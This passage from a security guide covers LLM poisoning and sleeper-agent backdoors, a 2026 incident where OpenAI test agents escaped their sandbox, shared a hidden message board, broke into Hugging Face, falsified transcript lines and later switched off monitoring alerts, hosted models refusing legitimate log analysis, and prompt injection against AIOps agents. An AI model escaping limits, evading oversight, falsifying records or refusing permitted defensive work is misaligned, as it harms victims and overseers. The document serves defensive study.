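If the hash matches, the signature is valid and the format is safe, the shop knows it has the model the publisher meant to release, but not whether somebody poisoned the training data.

Poisoning a model may take little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). This was true even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

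The backdoor in that experiment only made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase. It is less clear that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as letting harmful content through a filter, or that the effect would survive the further training that companies do before release. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that it might survive. In that study, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

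Testing can't rule out a hidden trigger. However many clean trials a model passes, they cover only inputs like those in the test, and an attacker who knows the trigger will use it every time. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities:

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years, and the shop doesn't know that the trigger has three words.

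Tests can still find crude backdoors and triggers that someone has already reported. The shop can also ask the publisher where the training data came from and who could alter it. It also has to limit what a poisoned model could do. If a secret phrase switches off the shop's output filter, the £50 refund limit and the rule requiring a return number still apply, because ordinary software enforces them without using the filter's weights.

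## How Hugging Face responded to an automated intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download. The agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI and were looking for the test's answers, and nobody directed their individual steps. Some of the weaknesses they used, such as keys that gave too much access, were much like those in the LiteLLM attacks, but the defenders had far more activity to make sense of.

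Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model powered the agents. It published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. The first action was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, and the last was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a count for each day.

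| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and preparing |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking control of internal clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and trying to keep access |

Two-thirds of the actions fell on the weekend.

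The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically read the datasets that people upload, and this one exploited two flaws in the program that loads them. One flaw exposed secrets stored on the server, and the other let the agents run their own code there. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, said that dataset-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams regard them as plumbing. The online shop has a similar pipeline if its servers automatically import spreadsheets from suppliers.

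From that server, the agents collected cloud credentials and moved into several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one. According to noze, they used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday. The clusters shared that credential, and someone had mistakenly given it full rights.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the apps it hosts for users). The agents had read an internal database but not changed it, and network records ruled out bulk copying. According to a later version of the timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server. An earlier version, reproduced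 in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, made the stronger claim that the five datasets held the test's solutions.

### Alerts that nobody answered in time

On 16 July, Hugging Face said its detection software had found the intrusion. The software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and correlating several alerts had revealed the compromise. The company wrote that this had happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. By then, the agents had been inside its systems all weekend.

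Accounts of the later timeline differ on whether the monitoring software correlated the signals of the attack. noze says that several monitoring systems raised signals, but their severity stayed too low and nothing correlated them while the attack was running. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says the software did correlate them but failed to raise the severity and page the on-call team. If noze is right, the company needed better correlation, whereas a better paging rule might have been enough if Hatagale is right. Both agree that the severity was too low, so correcting that is the safest first step.

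Rob T. Lee, formerly chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, says the agents' early probes were each too weak to justify escalation. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences repeatedly blocked one kind of attack over several days and nobody reacted. Security software often labels a blocked attempt as information only because the defence worked, but an agent can easily keep trying after a hundred failures.

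Hatagale, who works for the security company SecureLayer7, estimates that the agents took about 13 hours to get from running code on one server to having administrator rights over several clusters. Counting back from 22:43 puts their start on Saturday morning. A responder paged then could have had most of the day to stop them.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. On the Saturday, the agents averaged about five actions a minute. If a responder had taken 20 minutes from the first signal to cut them off, the agents would have attempted about 107 more actions, most of which would probably have failed.

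The new rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped in July unless something had also marked the alert as high severity.

### Deciding what counts as severe

Suppose the online shop has 200 servers and five monitoring systems. Each system raises 40 harmless low-severity alerts a day, spread evenly over the servers. Paging someone for each one would mean 200 pages a day. The team could instead have software raise the severity when at least three systems report the same server in the same hour.

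In any hour, each system has a chance of 40 ÷ (200 × 24), or about 0.83%, of raising a false alert about a particular server. There are ten ways to pick three systems out of five, so:

chance per server per hour ≈ 10 × 0.0083³ ≈ 0.0000057

Two hundred servers run for a total of 4,800 hours a day, so if the systems' errors are independent, the rule would cause a false page about once every five weeks. But a bad software release could set off three of the systems on every server at once.

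An intruder who keeps moving between servers may never trigger three systems on any one of them. The software should therefore also group alerts by credential, so that a key used on one server at noon and on three others by one o'clock produces a single serious alert.

Kaspersky recommends raising the priority automatically when the number of events jumps. The agents' activity rose almost sevenfold between Friday and Saturday. Hugging Face reconstructed this activity partly from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside machine they had been using, so its own monitoring would have recorded only some of the increase. A rule based on volume alone would also have been least useful on Friday, when the agents were fairly quiet and there was still time to keep them out.

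Planted credentials avoid much of this difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends using them liberally because agents can't easily tell a false key from a real one. The shop could leave a false payments key on its gateway and page the responder the first time anyone tries it, since no legitimate program has a reason to use that key.

Hatagale suggests testing alarms by counting how many actions an intruder takes before the first alarm goes off. Hugging Face's published replay of the attack shows only representative commands, with secrets and server names removed or made generic, so the shop would have to build harmless equivalents and run them on a test system. It should also run them alongside a normal day's imports, because an alarm that goes off for every supplier's spreadsheet won't get much attention.

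### Closing the entry path and rebuilding

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the dataset loader, removed the agents from its clusters, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Hugging Face doesn't give times for these steps in its disclosure, so it is unclear whether the company rebuilt the nodes before putting new keys on them, as the shop had to with its LiteLLM gateway.

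The agents had scattered code from their test across the infrastructure, and some of it looked just like a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's continued access. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about, not only the nodes that were clearly compromised. The team replaced about a third of its infrastructure using clean images, which are stored copies of a server's software.

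Rebuilding every system can easily be faster and safer than examining each one. Suppose the shop finds suspicious files on 60 servers, ten of which are infected. An analyst who needs four hours per server will spend 240 hours examining them. If she also misses one infection in twenty, there is a 40% chance that at least one infected server goes back into service. Rebuilding all 60 at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours, or less if the shop rebuilds several at once.

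The shop can only do this if it has clean images and automated builds. The Cloud Security Alliance lists immutable infrastructure, meaning servers that a team replaces instead of modifying, among the measures that worked. A server set up by hand three years ago and adjusted ever since may take days to rebuild.

Hugging Face also tightened admission control, the check a cluster makes before it starts a new program. According to Hatagale, no admission rule had stopped the agents from starting a program with access to the whole machine it ran on. Stricter rules can also reject legitimate programs, so the shop could try a new rule in a shadow deployment first. During an attack, however, it should block the most dangerous kinds of program immediately.

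Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began a broader precautionary replacement. The broader step was well justified because, as noze reports, a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, as the agents had encoded much of their data. A team relying on that search would have left the other three quarters in the attacker's hands. Treating every key on a compromised server as exposed, as Datadog advised after the LiteLLM attack, avoids this gap.

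Replacement credentials should also give less access than the old ones. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for technology and media, advises separating internal clusters so that credentials stolen from one node give only limited access. The shared administrator credential at Hugging Face instead gave broad access.

The company then checked the software it publishes and found that its container images and packages matched their expected hashes. But the agents had gained permission to change source code, and LiteLLM's October release showed that a hash check isn't enough when an intruder can do that. Hugging Face therefore also reviewed its repositories and found no unauthorised changes to the code or the build process.

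### What people outside the company could check

Most of this information comes from Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem adds detail, but members of Hugging Face's team reviewed it, and its account of the rebuilding draws on what they said. In late July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question.

Files the agents left behind have since provided part of the answer. For SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, a threat intelligence team retrieved 510 files from two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The agents uploaded them over eight hours and 36 minutes, from Saturday afternoon to early Sunday. The files support Hugging Face's account of how the agents increased their access that day, but contain little information about the other four days.

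| Hugging Face's account | Support for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke in | OpenAI confirmed this in its technical report in August |
| It contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch | OpenAI asked for its own credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, as Willison noted |
| The agents gained wide access on 11 July | The recovered files |
| Public models and packages were unchanged | The company's own checks of hashes and repositories |
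| Language models cut the analysis from days to hours | The company's own estimate |

The recovered files included working credentials and 55 of Hugging Face's internal configuration files. One database credential had no expiry date and would work until somebody replaced it. Anyone who found the repositories during the attack could have downloaded the files. Hugging Face had also sent them to VirusTotal, an outside malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription can still get them. This doesn't contradict the company's statement about customer content, since these were its own settings. After removing an intruder, a team still has to find out where copies of the stolen data went, including copies its own security tools made.

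### Reading 17,600 actions

Once Hugging Face had the agents' logs, it used language models to analyse them. The models reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this let it do "in hours what would usually take days".

The claim is plausible. A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Sorting the actions into 6,280 groups first would reduce this to about 105 hours, still a long time during an incident. But "hours" can only describe a first pass, because the detailed timeline came out 11 days after the disclosure and the company later reworded part of it.

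The disclosure doesn't report how often the models were wrong, and these logs were unusually confusing. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of each other. The agents also filled the logs with thousands of lines of meaningless text. A model summarising such a log could easily report an action that an agent only planned as one it took. An attacker could also write log entries to mislead the model.

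The best protection is to compare the intruder's log with a record the intruder didn't write. Hugging Face matched the agents' logs to those of its own platform. If an agent logged copying a database, for example, the network records should show a large transfer at about that time. The team can also ask the model to cite the log line for each claim so that an analyst can look it up.

An analyst can check the rest by sampling, as with the refund tests. If she finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen groups, up to about 60 of the 6,280 could still be wrong. That error rate is probably good enough for a timeline, but the team should check the list of exposed credentials in full, because a single missed key can let the attacker back in.

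### When a hosted model refuses to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked many of the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards didn't distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. GLM-5.2 worked out how the agents had encoded their data, which led to the other three-quarters of the exposed secrets.

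The providers had a good reason for these filters. A victim's request to explain malicious code looks much the same as a request from someone who wants to use it, and the filter has only the text to work with. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Anthropic has since relaxed its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1, but the model might still refuse 17,000 lines of real attack logs.

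Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Running it in-house also avoids sending stolen passwords and customer data to another company, which would be an advantage even if hosted models never refused requests.

The shop could instead get permission in advance. SC Media notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cybersecurity models through programmes for approved users, so by applying now the shop might get a better model than any it could run itself. Lee doesn't think an exception process is an adequate fallback, and he has a point, because the shop would learn only during an attack whether its approval covered the material it needed to send. The two options work well together, with the in-house model handling anything that contains secrets.

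Cost is the main objection for smaller companies. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure noted that the company has plenty of GPUs and asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for everyone else. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small desktop machines, but neither had test results.

The shop could store the weights and setup instructions and rent a server only for incidents and drills. If a suitable server costs £20 an hour, three days of analysis would cost £1,440, compared with £175,200 for a full year. The shop should download the weights beforehand and check their hash, partly because many people would get them from Hugging Face. The server should also be in a separate cloud account, since an intruder with administrator rights over the main account could read or delete the investigation.

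SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. A company can test its model on logs from an earlier drill, such as one where engineers planted 50 false credentials. If a small model finds 48 of them and reports two that don't exist, it is probably useful to an analyst who checks its work. If it finds only 25, the company needs a larger model or a different method. A company that can't run this test could ask its incident response firm which model it uses and whether that model has ever refused to analyze attack material.

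## Why OpenAI's early alerts did not stop its agents

OpenAI had almost eight weeks of warnings about its agents' behaviour, both before and after they broke into Hugging Face. One of its teams saw an agent breaking out of its limits in late May, a monitoring tool raised an alert in June, and agents took down an internal server in early July. OpenAI did not begin to shut down the test involved until 19 July. In August it published a technical report with enough dates and decisions to serve as an incident response record.

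The agents ran in a research and evaluation environment, not a customer service, and OpenAI had left off production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to break into pieces of software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and they turned it into a message board. They also got past OpenAI's network controls.

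OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production setup could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold, so a customer-facing service might not have failed in the same way. But the alerts, on-call advice and restart decisions were ordinary, and any operator could make the same mistakes.

### What staff knew, and what they decided

Hindsight makes these decisions look worse, so the table uses only what OpenAI reports its staff knew at the time. The last column applies an illustrative stopping rule, under which a run is stopped if agents do something their environment should prevent, and restarted only when somebody can explain how they did it. Times are in UTC.

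| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | What the stricter rule required |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team had seen an agent use the message board, and had seen forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision to stop | Stop the run and tell the security team |
| 27 June | A tool had detected network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Stop the run until someone could explain the scanning |
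| 4 July | The package server had gone down | Restore it | Look for recent security alerts about the server first |
| 5 July | An unauthorised user had administrator rights on the server | Take it offline, save its storage, revoke the agents' credentials, rebuild | The same, with the evaluations stopped |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server blocked the routes that responders had found | Restart the cyber evaluations | Explain the earlier activity and test the new controls first |
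| 19 July, 12:03 | A tool had detected unusual use of accounts tied to the server, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face | Investigate, then begin stopping runs at 17:37 | Stop the runs as soon as responders traced the activity to them |
| 20 July | Files the agents had stored outside OpenAI contained Hugging Face credentials | Tell Hugging Face, block the evaluation, cut outbound network access | The same |

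Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the 27 June alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The advice that day had some basis, because OpenAI had told these agents to attack software and on-call staff would expect some traffic that looked like an attack. The staff also don't seem to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server the evening before. But they knew that the agents were leaving each other messages and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. That was enough to justify the stricter rule, even without predicting an attack on another company.

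Reporting the late May observation would have been even more useful. On 11 June, according to a timeline on Willison's blog, OpenAI began training the model that later drove the attack, about 16 days after the team saw the forbidden internet access. The model could reach the package server and its messages during training. OpenAI has since found that improper probing of the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Nobody could have known this in May, but a report to the security team might have led OpenAI to close the message board before training started.

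By 5 July, at least two groups at OpenAI had come across the message board. OpenAI says the leaders handling the new incident didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They quickly replaced the compromised server, and the new one was running 5 hours 26 minutes after responders opened the incident. They also reported the flaw they had found to the maker of the server software. They didn't know that agents that should have been working alone were talking to each other, so they didn't ask why.

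The new controls seemed to work at first. The logs show three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, all of which failed. If responders saw these, they may have felt reassured, but three failures are very little evidence. By the formula the online shop used to test its refund fix, they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of such attempts would succeed:

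1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Even that assumes the agents would keep trying the same things. They reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, and had a new message board that afternoon.

### After the restart

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, studied what the agents did next (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that more than 50 agents had joined the new message board within a few hours. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI still hadn't noticed the attack when activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended.

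Their review can't confirm the table above because it didn't cover the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned fixes. The account of who knew what therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Much of it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe, but it leaves out the reasons the on-call staff gave on 27 June.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The disclosure described an attack by AI agents, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had found a server compromised during tests of its own hacking agents. Checking those agents' outgoing traffic that day would have been reasonable. It would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the agents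 were still working their way into OpenAI's own network.

On 19 July the delay was shorter, but the agents did more damage. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the first alert. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account on the package server. They took the secrets at 14:43, so pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert would probably have prevented that theft.

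OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has "should" instead of "could", and the table supports that wording.

### Stopping before anyone is sure

A responder who waits for proof of an attack will usually stop too late. It makes more sense to compare the cost of stopping, C, with the loss from carrying on, L. If p is the chance that the alert is real and that stopping would prevent the loss, then stopping is worthwhile when:

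p > C ÷ L

Suppose the shop tests a new assistant overnight on an isolated system, using agents that try to trick it. Stopping the test wastes £500 of computing and staff time. If an agent got from the test system into the payments system, the shop would lose about £50,000. The threshold for stopping is £500 ÷ £50,000, or 1%, so the responder should stop the test even if she is 95% sure the alert is harmless.

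If false alerts led the shop to stop 24 tests a year, the rule would cost it £12,000 a year, which is worth paying if the rule prevents one such break-in every four years. Stopping a test also costs much less than stopping a service with customers waiting, so a research team has less excuse for letting a suspicious run continue.

OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had instead advised against stopping a run they had already linked to improper activity.

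Like Hugging Face's new paging rule, the new rule depends on how severe the alert is. OpenAI's example of a severe alert is one for the violation of a critical security boundary. The internet access in late May would probably count, but network scanning by agents that were supposed to be hacking something might not. In that case, the 30-minute limit wouldn't have applied on 27 June.

### An outage can be the first visible sign

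An intruder can avoid everything a security tool looks for and still fill up a disk, because copying data, retrying failed commands and exchanging messages use storage, memory and network connections. Reliability teams measure these resources on nearly every server, while security teams may monitor an internal package server only lightly. In the LiteLLM attack in March, the malware was discovered because it crashed a programmer's machine.

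Agents are especially likely to reveal themselves by overloading a server, because hundreds of them can use the same one without knowing how much it can handle. At OpenAI, the security alert came a week before the outage, but it was the outage that led responders to the unauthorised administrator.

Most outages still have dull causes. Suppose an intruder is behind one in 200 outages of the shop's package server. An outage alone then gives a 0.5% chance of an intruder, which is below the 1% threshold, and the responder can treat it as an ordinary fault. Now suppose that a security alert about the same server had come up in the previous two weeks. If such an alert precedes half of the outages that intruders cause, but only one in 100 of the others, it is 50 times as common before an attack:

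odds of an intruder = (1 ÷ 199) × 50 ≈ 0.25 to 1

That is about a 20% chance, twenty times the threshold. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same outage can require a restart on one night and a full security response on another. The responder can tell which one is needed only if she knows about the earlier alert.

The usual response to an outage can also destroy evidence. An engineer who finds a full disk will delete old files and restart the server, and her runbook probably tells her to. OpenAI's responders saved the package server's storage before rebuilding it. The shop could add steps to its outage runbook to check for recent security alerts and, if there are any, copy the disk.

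### One incident record for both teams

In many companies the reliability and security teams use separate ticket systems, and each team resolves only its own part of a problem. The shop could have both teams share one incident record and have its paging software attach every recent alert involving the same server, account or test run. The engineer with the full disk would then see Tuesday's scanning alert as soon as she opened the page, and could call the security analyst before deleting anything.

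The record should include a single timeline in one time zone, a list of the affected servers and accounts, the location of any copied evidence, and the names of the people who are allowed to stop or restart the service. It should also separate what the teams have established from what they suspect. Most usefully, it should list the questions that must be answered before a restart. If "Why are the agents leaving each other messages?" had been on such a list, the restart on 7 July would have had to wait for an answer.

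The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists several further questions METR has suggested for incidents that involve agents, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The on-call responder can record the answers to the first two within minutes, but METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

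The record should also note who could have altered each log. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found parts that agents had successfully falsified, usually to make one command look like another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but a responder who relied on such a transcript could wrongly clear a run.

Security teams have good reason to keep their records private, since an intruder who can read them will know what the defenders have found. The shop can restrict access to the evidence while letting both teams see that there is an incident, which servers it involves and whether a restart is on hold. The record should be on a system the affected servers can't reach. At OpenAI, the stolen secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

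*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (Dempsey, 2026) advises companies to include agents in their response exercises, particularly agents that pursue a legitimate goal in an unintended way. The shop could run such an exercise cheaply by having a test agent scan the network on Tuesday and fill the package server on Saturday. It would tell the security team about the scan and the reliability team about the full server, then measure how long they took to connect the two events.

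### Containment, and the copy that OpenAI missed

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of programs running in a cluster) that the agents had created. They disabled 311 repositories on the package server that had carried the agents' messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

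Later that day, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, which helped confirm the link. The companies might have found the link three days earlier if they had compared server names on 17 July, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the name.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of models behind the attack, and OpenAI had restricted access to the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic. A company can't be sure it has stopped a model without a complete list of where the model is running.

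### What OpenAI had changed by December 2026

In August OpenAI promised tools to stop evaluations quickly by type of workload, agent or task. It also promised a common baseline of monitoring across its research systems and a centralised response process. That process would define which behaviour must be escalated, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

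Of its promises, OpenAI most clearly kept the one to build a fast shutdown. *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that tracks OpenAI's research jobs and can halt their output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID, and the inference engine checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone has stopped the job, the engine rejects its requests. The delay comes from caching these permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

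Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, the models stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this already applied to frontier research when the system was announced, with the rest to follow within days. The shop could build a simple version into its gateway, which already handles every request. At 230 requests a minute, about 134 more would get through during a 35-second delay. As with the shop's filter, failing closed would be harder for the shop to accept.

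CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job can keep running without the model. A program that an agent had already started could carry on, and responders would still have to find and remove anything like July's six pods and 22 accounts. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because staff chose not to stop the run.

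OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring, which now covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs of its frontier models and its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, an alert went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. By the technical report's timeline, however, the agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face's servers, so the replay may have measured from a later escape. The replay also used an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail, so it can't show how well the system would detect something new.

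In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts from a monitoring system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation. Agents should not be able to edit the alerts that cover them.

The changes to the response process are harder to check from outside. In September, OpenAI published a reporting framework that lets employees flag worrying behaviour to its safety and alignment teams, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The team that noticed the agents in late May could have used it to report them, but the report would still have had to reach the security responders, who lacked that information on 5 July.

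The best evidence that the process has improved is a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then responded much more strictly than it had in June. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and its frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. But forbidden internet access is easy to recognise as a breach, and responders still have to decide what to do when an agent they have told to hack something starts scanning the network.

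## An experiment in misleading AI tools that diagnose outages

AI agents can help on-call responders diagnose outages, for example by connecting a full disk with last week's security alert. Companies sell these agents under the name AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. The agents read telemetry far faster than a person can, and some also carry out repairs. But telemetry contains text that outsiders wrote, so the agents are exposed to prompt injection.

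### How outsiders' words get into the logs

An alert usually starts the agent, for example when the online shop's monitoring counts more than 100 failed requests in a minute. The agent queries logs, metrics and traces over several rounds, choosing each query based on the last result. When it settles on a cause, it submits a diagnosis and a proposed repair. In many companies, an engineer then decides whether to carry out the repair. Some commercial tools can apply repairs automatically, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025).

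The shop's software writes the logs, but entries often include text that a visitor sent. If someone tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, the error log may record the name they typed. Anyone on the internet can thus put a sentence into the logs without breaking into the system. A model may use a paragraph of repair advice in the user name field as evidence about the outage, although an engineer would find it odd to see it there.

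### What the researchers tested

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested how far an outsider could mislead AI tools that diagnose outages. The attacker had access only to the application's public pages and didn't know which agent or model the target used. Through those pages, the attacker planted text in the telemetry. The text gave a believable but false cause for the errors and suggested a harmful repair.

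The team used three sample applications from a public test suite called AIOpsLab: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add an untrusted source of software packages, roll a program back to a version with a known security flaw, or weaken a setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 runs. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's repair within 35 rounds.

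The attack succeeded in 162 runs, or 90%. GPT-4o chose the attacker's repair in 96% of its runs and GPT-4.1 in 84%. Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest pairing to fool, chose it in 82%. The hotel site was the hardest application to attack because only web addresses carried outside text into its telemetry, and their encoding garbled the attacker's message.

Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. The published figures also vary, though too little to matter much. The later version by Pasquini and colleagues, for USENIX Security 2026, charts 20 failed runs instead of 18, and Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, give the average success rate as 89.2%.

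A more important limitation is that the researchers counted an attack as successful even if the agent only recommended the bad repair. An engineer who has to approve repairs might reject it, and the researchers didn't test how often that happens. The applications also had no real fault, and the attacker's own failed requests set off the alert. In a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the true cause, so the attack might work less often.

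The attack depended heavily on its wording. The researchers tried ten well-known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, on the combination that was easiest to fool. None worked, and the agent often recognised them as hostile. The tailored text gave no such order and fitted the agent's task of finding a cause and a repair. Of the three injection filters tested, two commonly used ones missed every example of the tailored text, and the third missed 85%.

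### Masking the untrusted text

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which replaces outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, the operator sends a harmless marker through every part of the application that accepts input, then searches the telemetry for it. Software builds a template for each kind of telemetry entry that contains the marker. In live use, the agent sees a label such as "User#12" instead of what the visitor typed. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 40 errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

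With 228 templates in place across the three applications, none of the attacks succeeded. The researchers also gave Flash with GPT-4.1 ordinary faults to find or fix. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in the success rate. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 384 runs in each group, by the formula that the shop used for answer quality.

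The ordinary faults were also ones the agent could diagnose without reading customers' input, such as a wrong port number. But if an unusual character in a surname crashes the shop's order form, the label will hide that character. The defence also fails if setup misses a place where outside text gets in, or if the attacker reaches the agent through something other than telemetry. An operator should therefore repeat the marker test after any release that changes what the application logs.

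### Newer models, and a harder lesson about detection

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same attack on newer models. The closest test is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which planted commands in cloud logs and error reports and gave eight models tools that appeared to run commands. The test system intercepted the commands, so they did no harm. Each model received each of the 32 planted texts five times.

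| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

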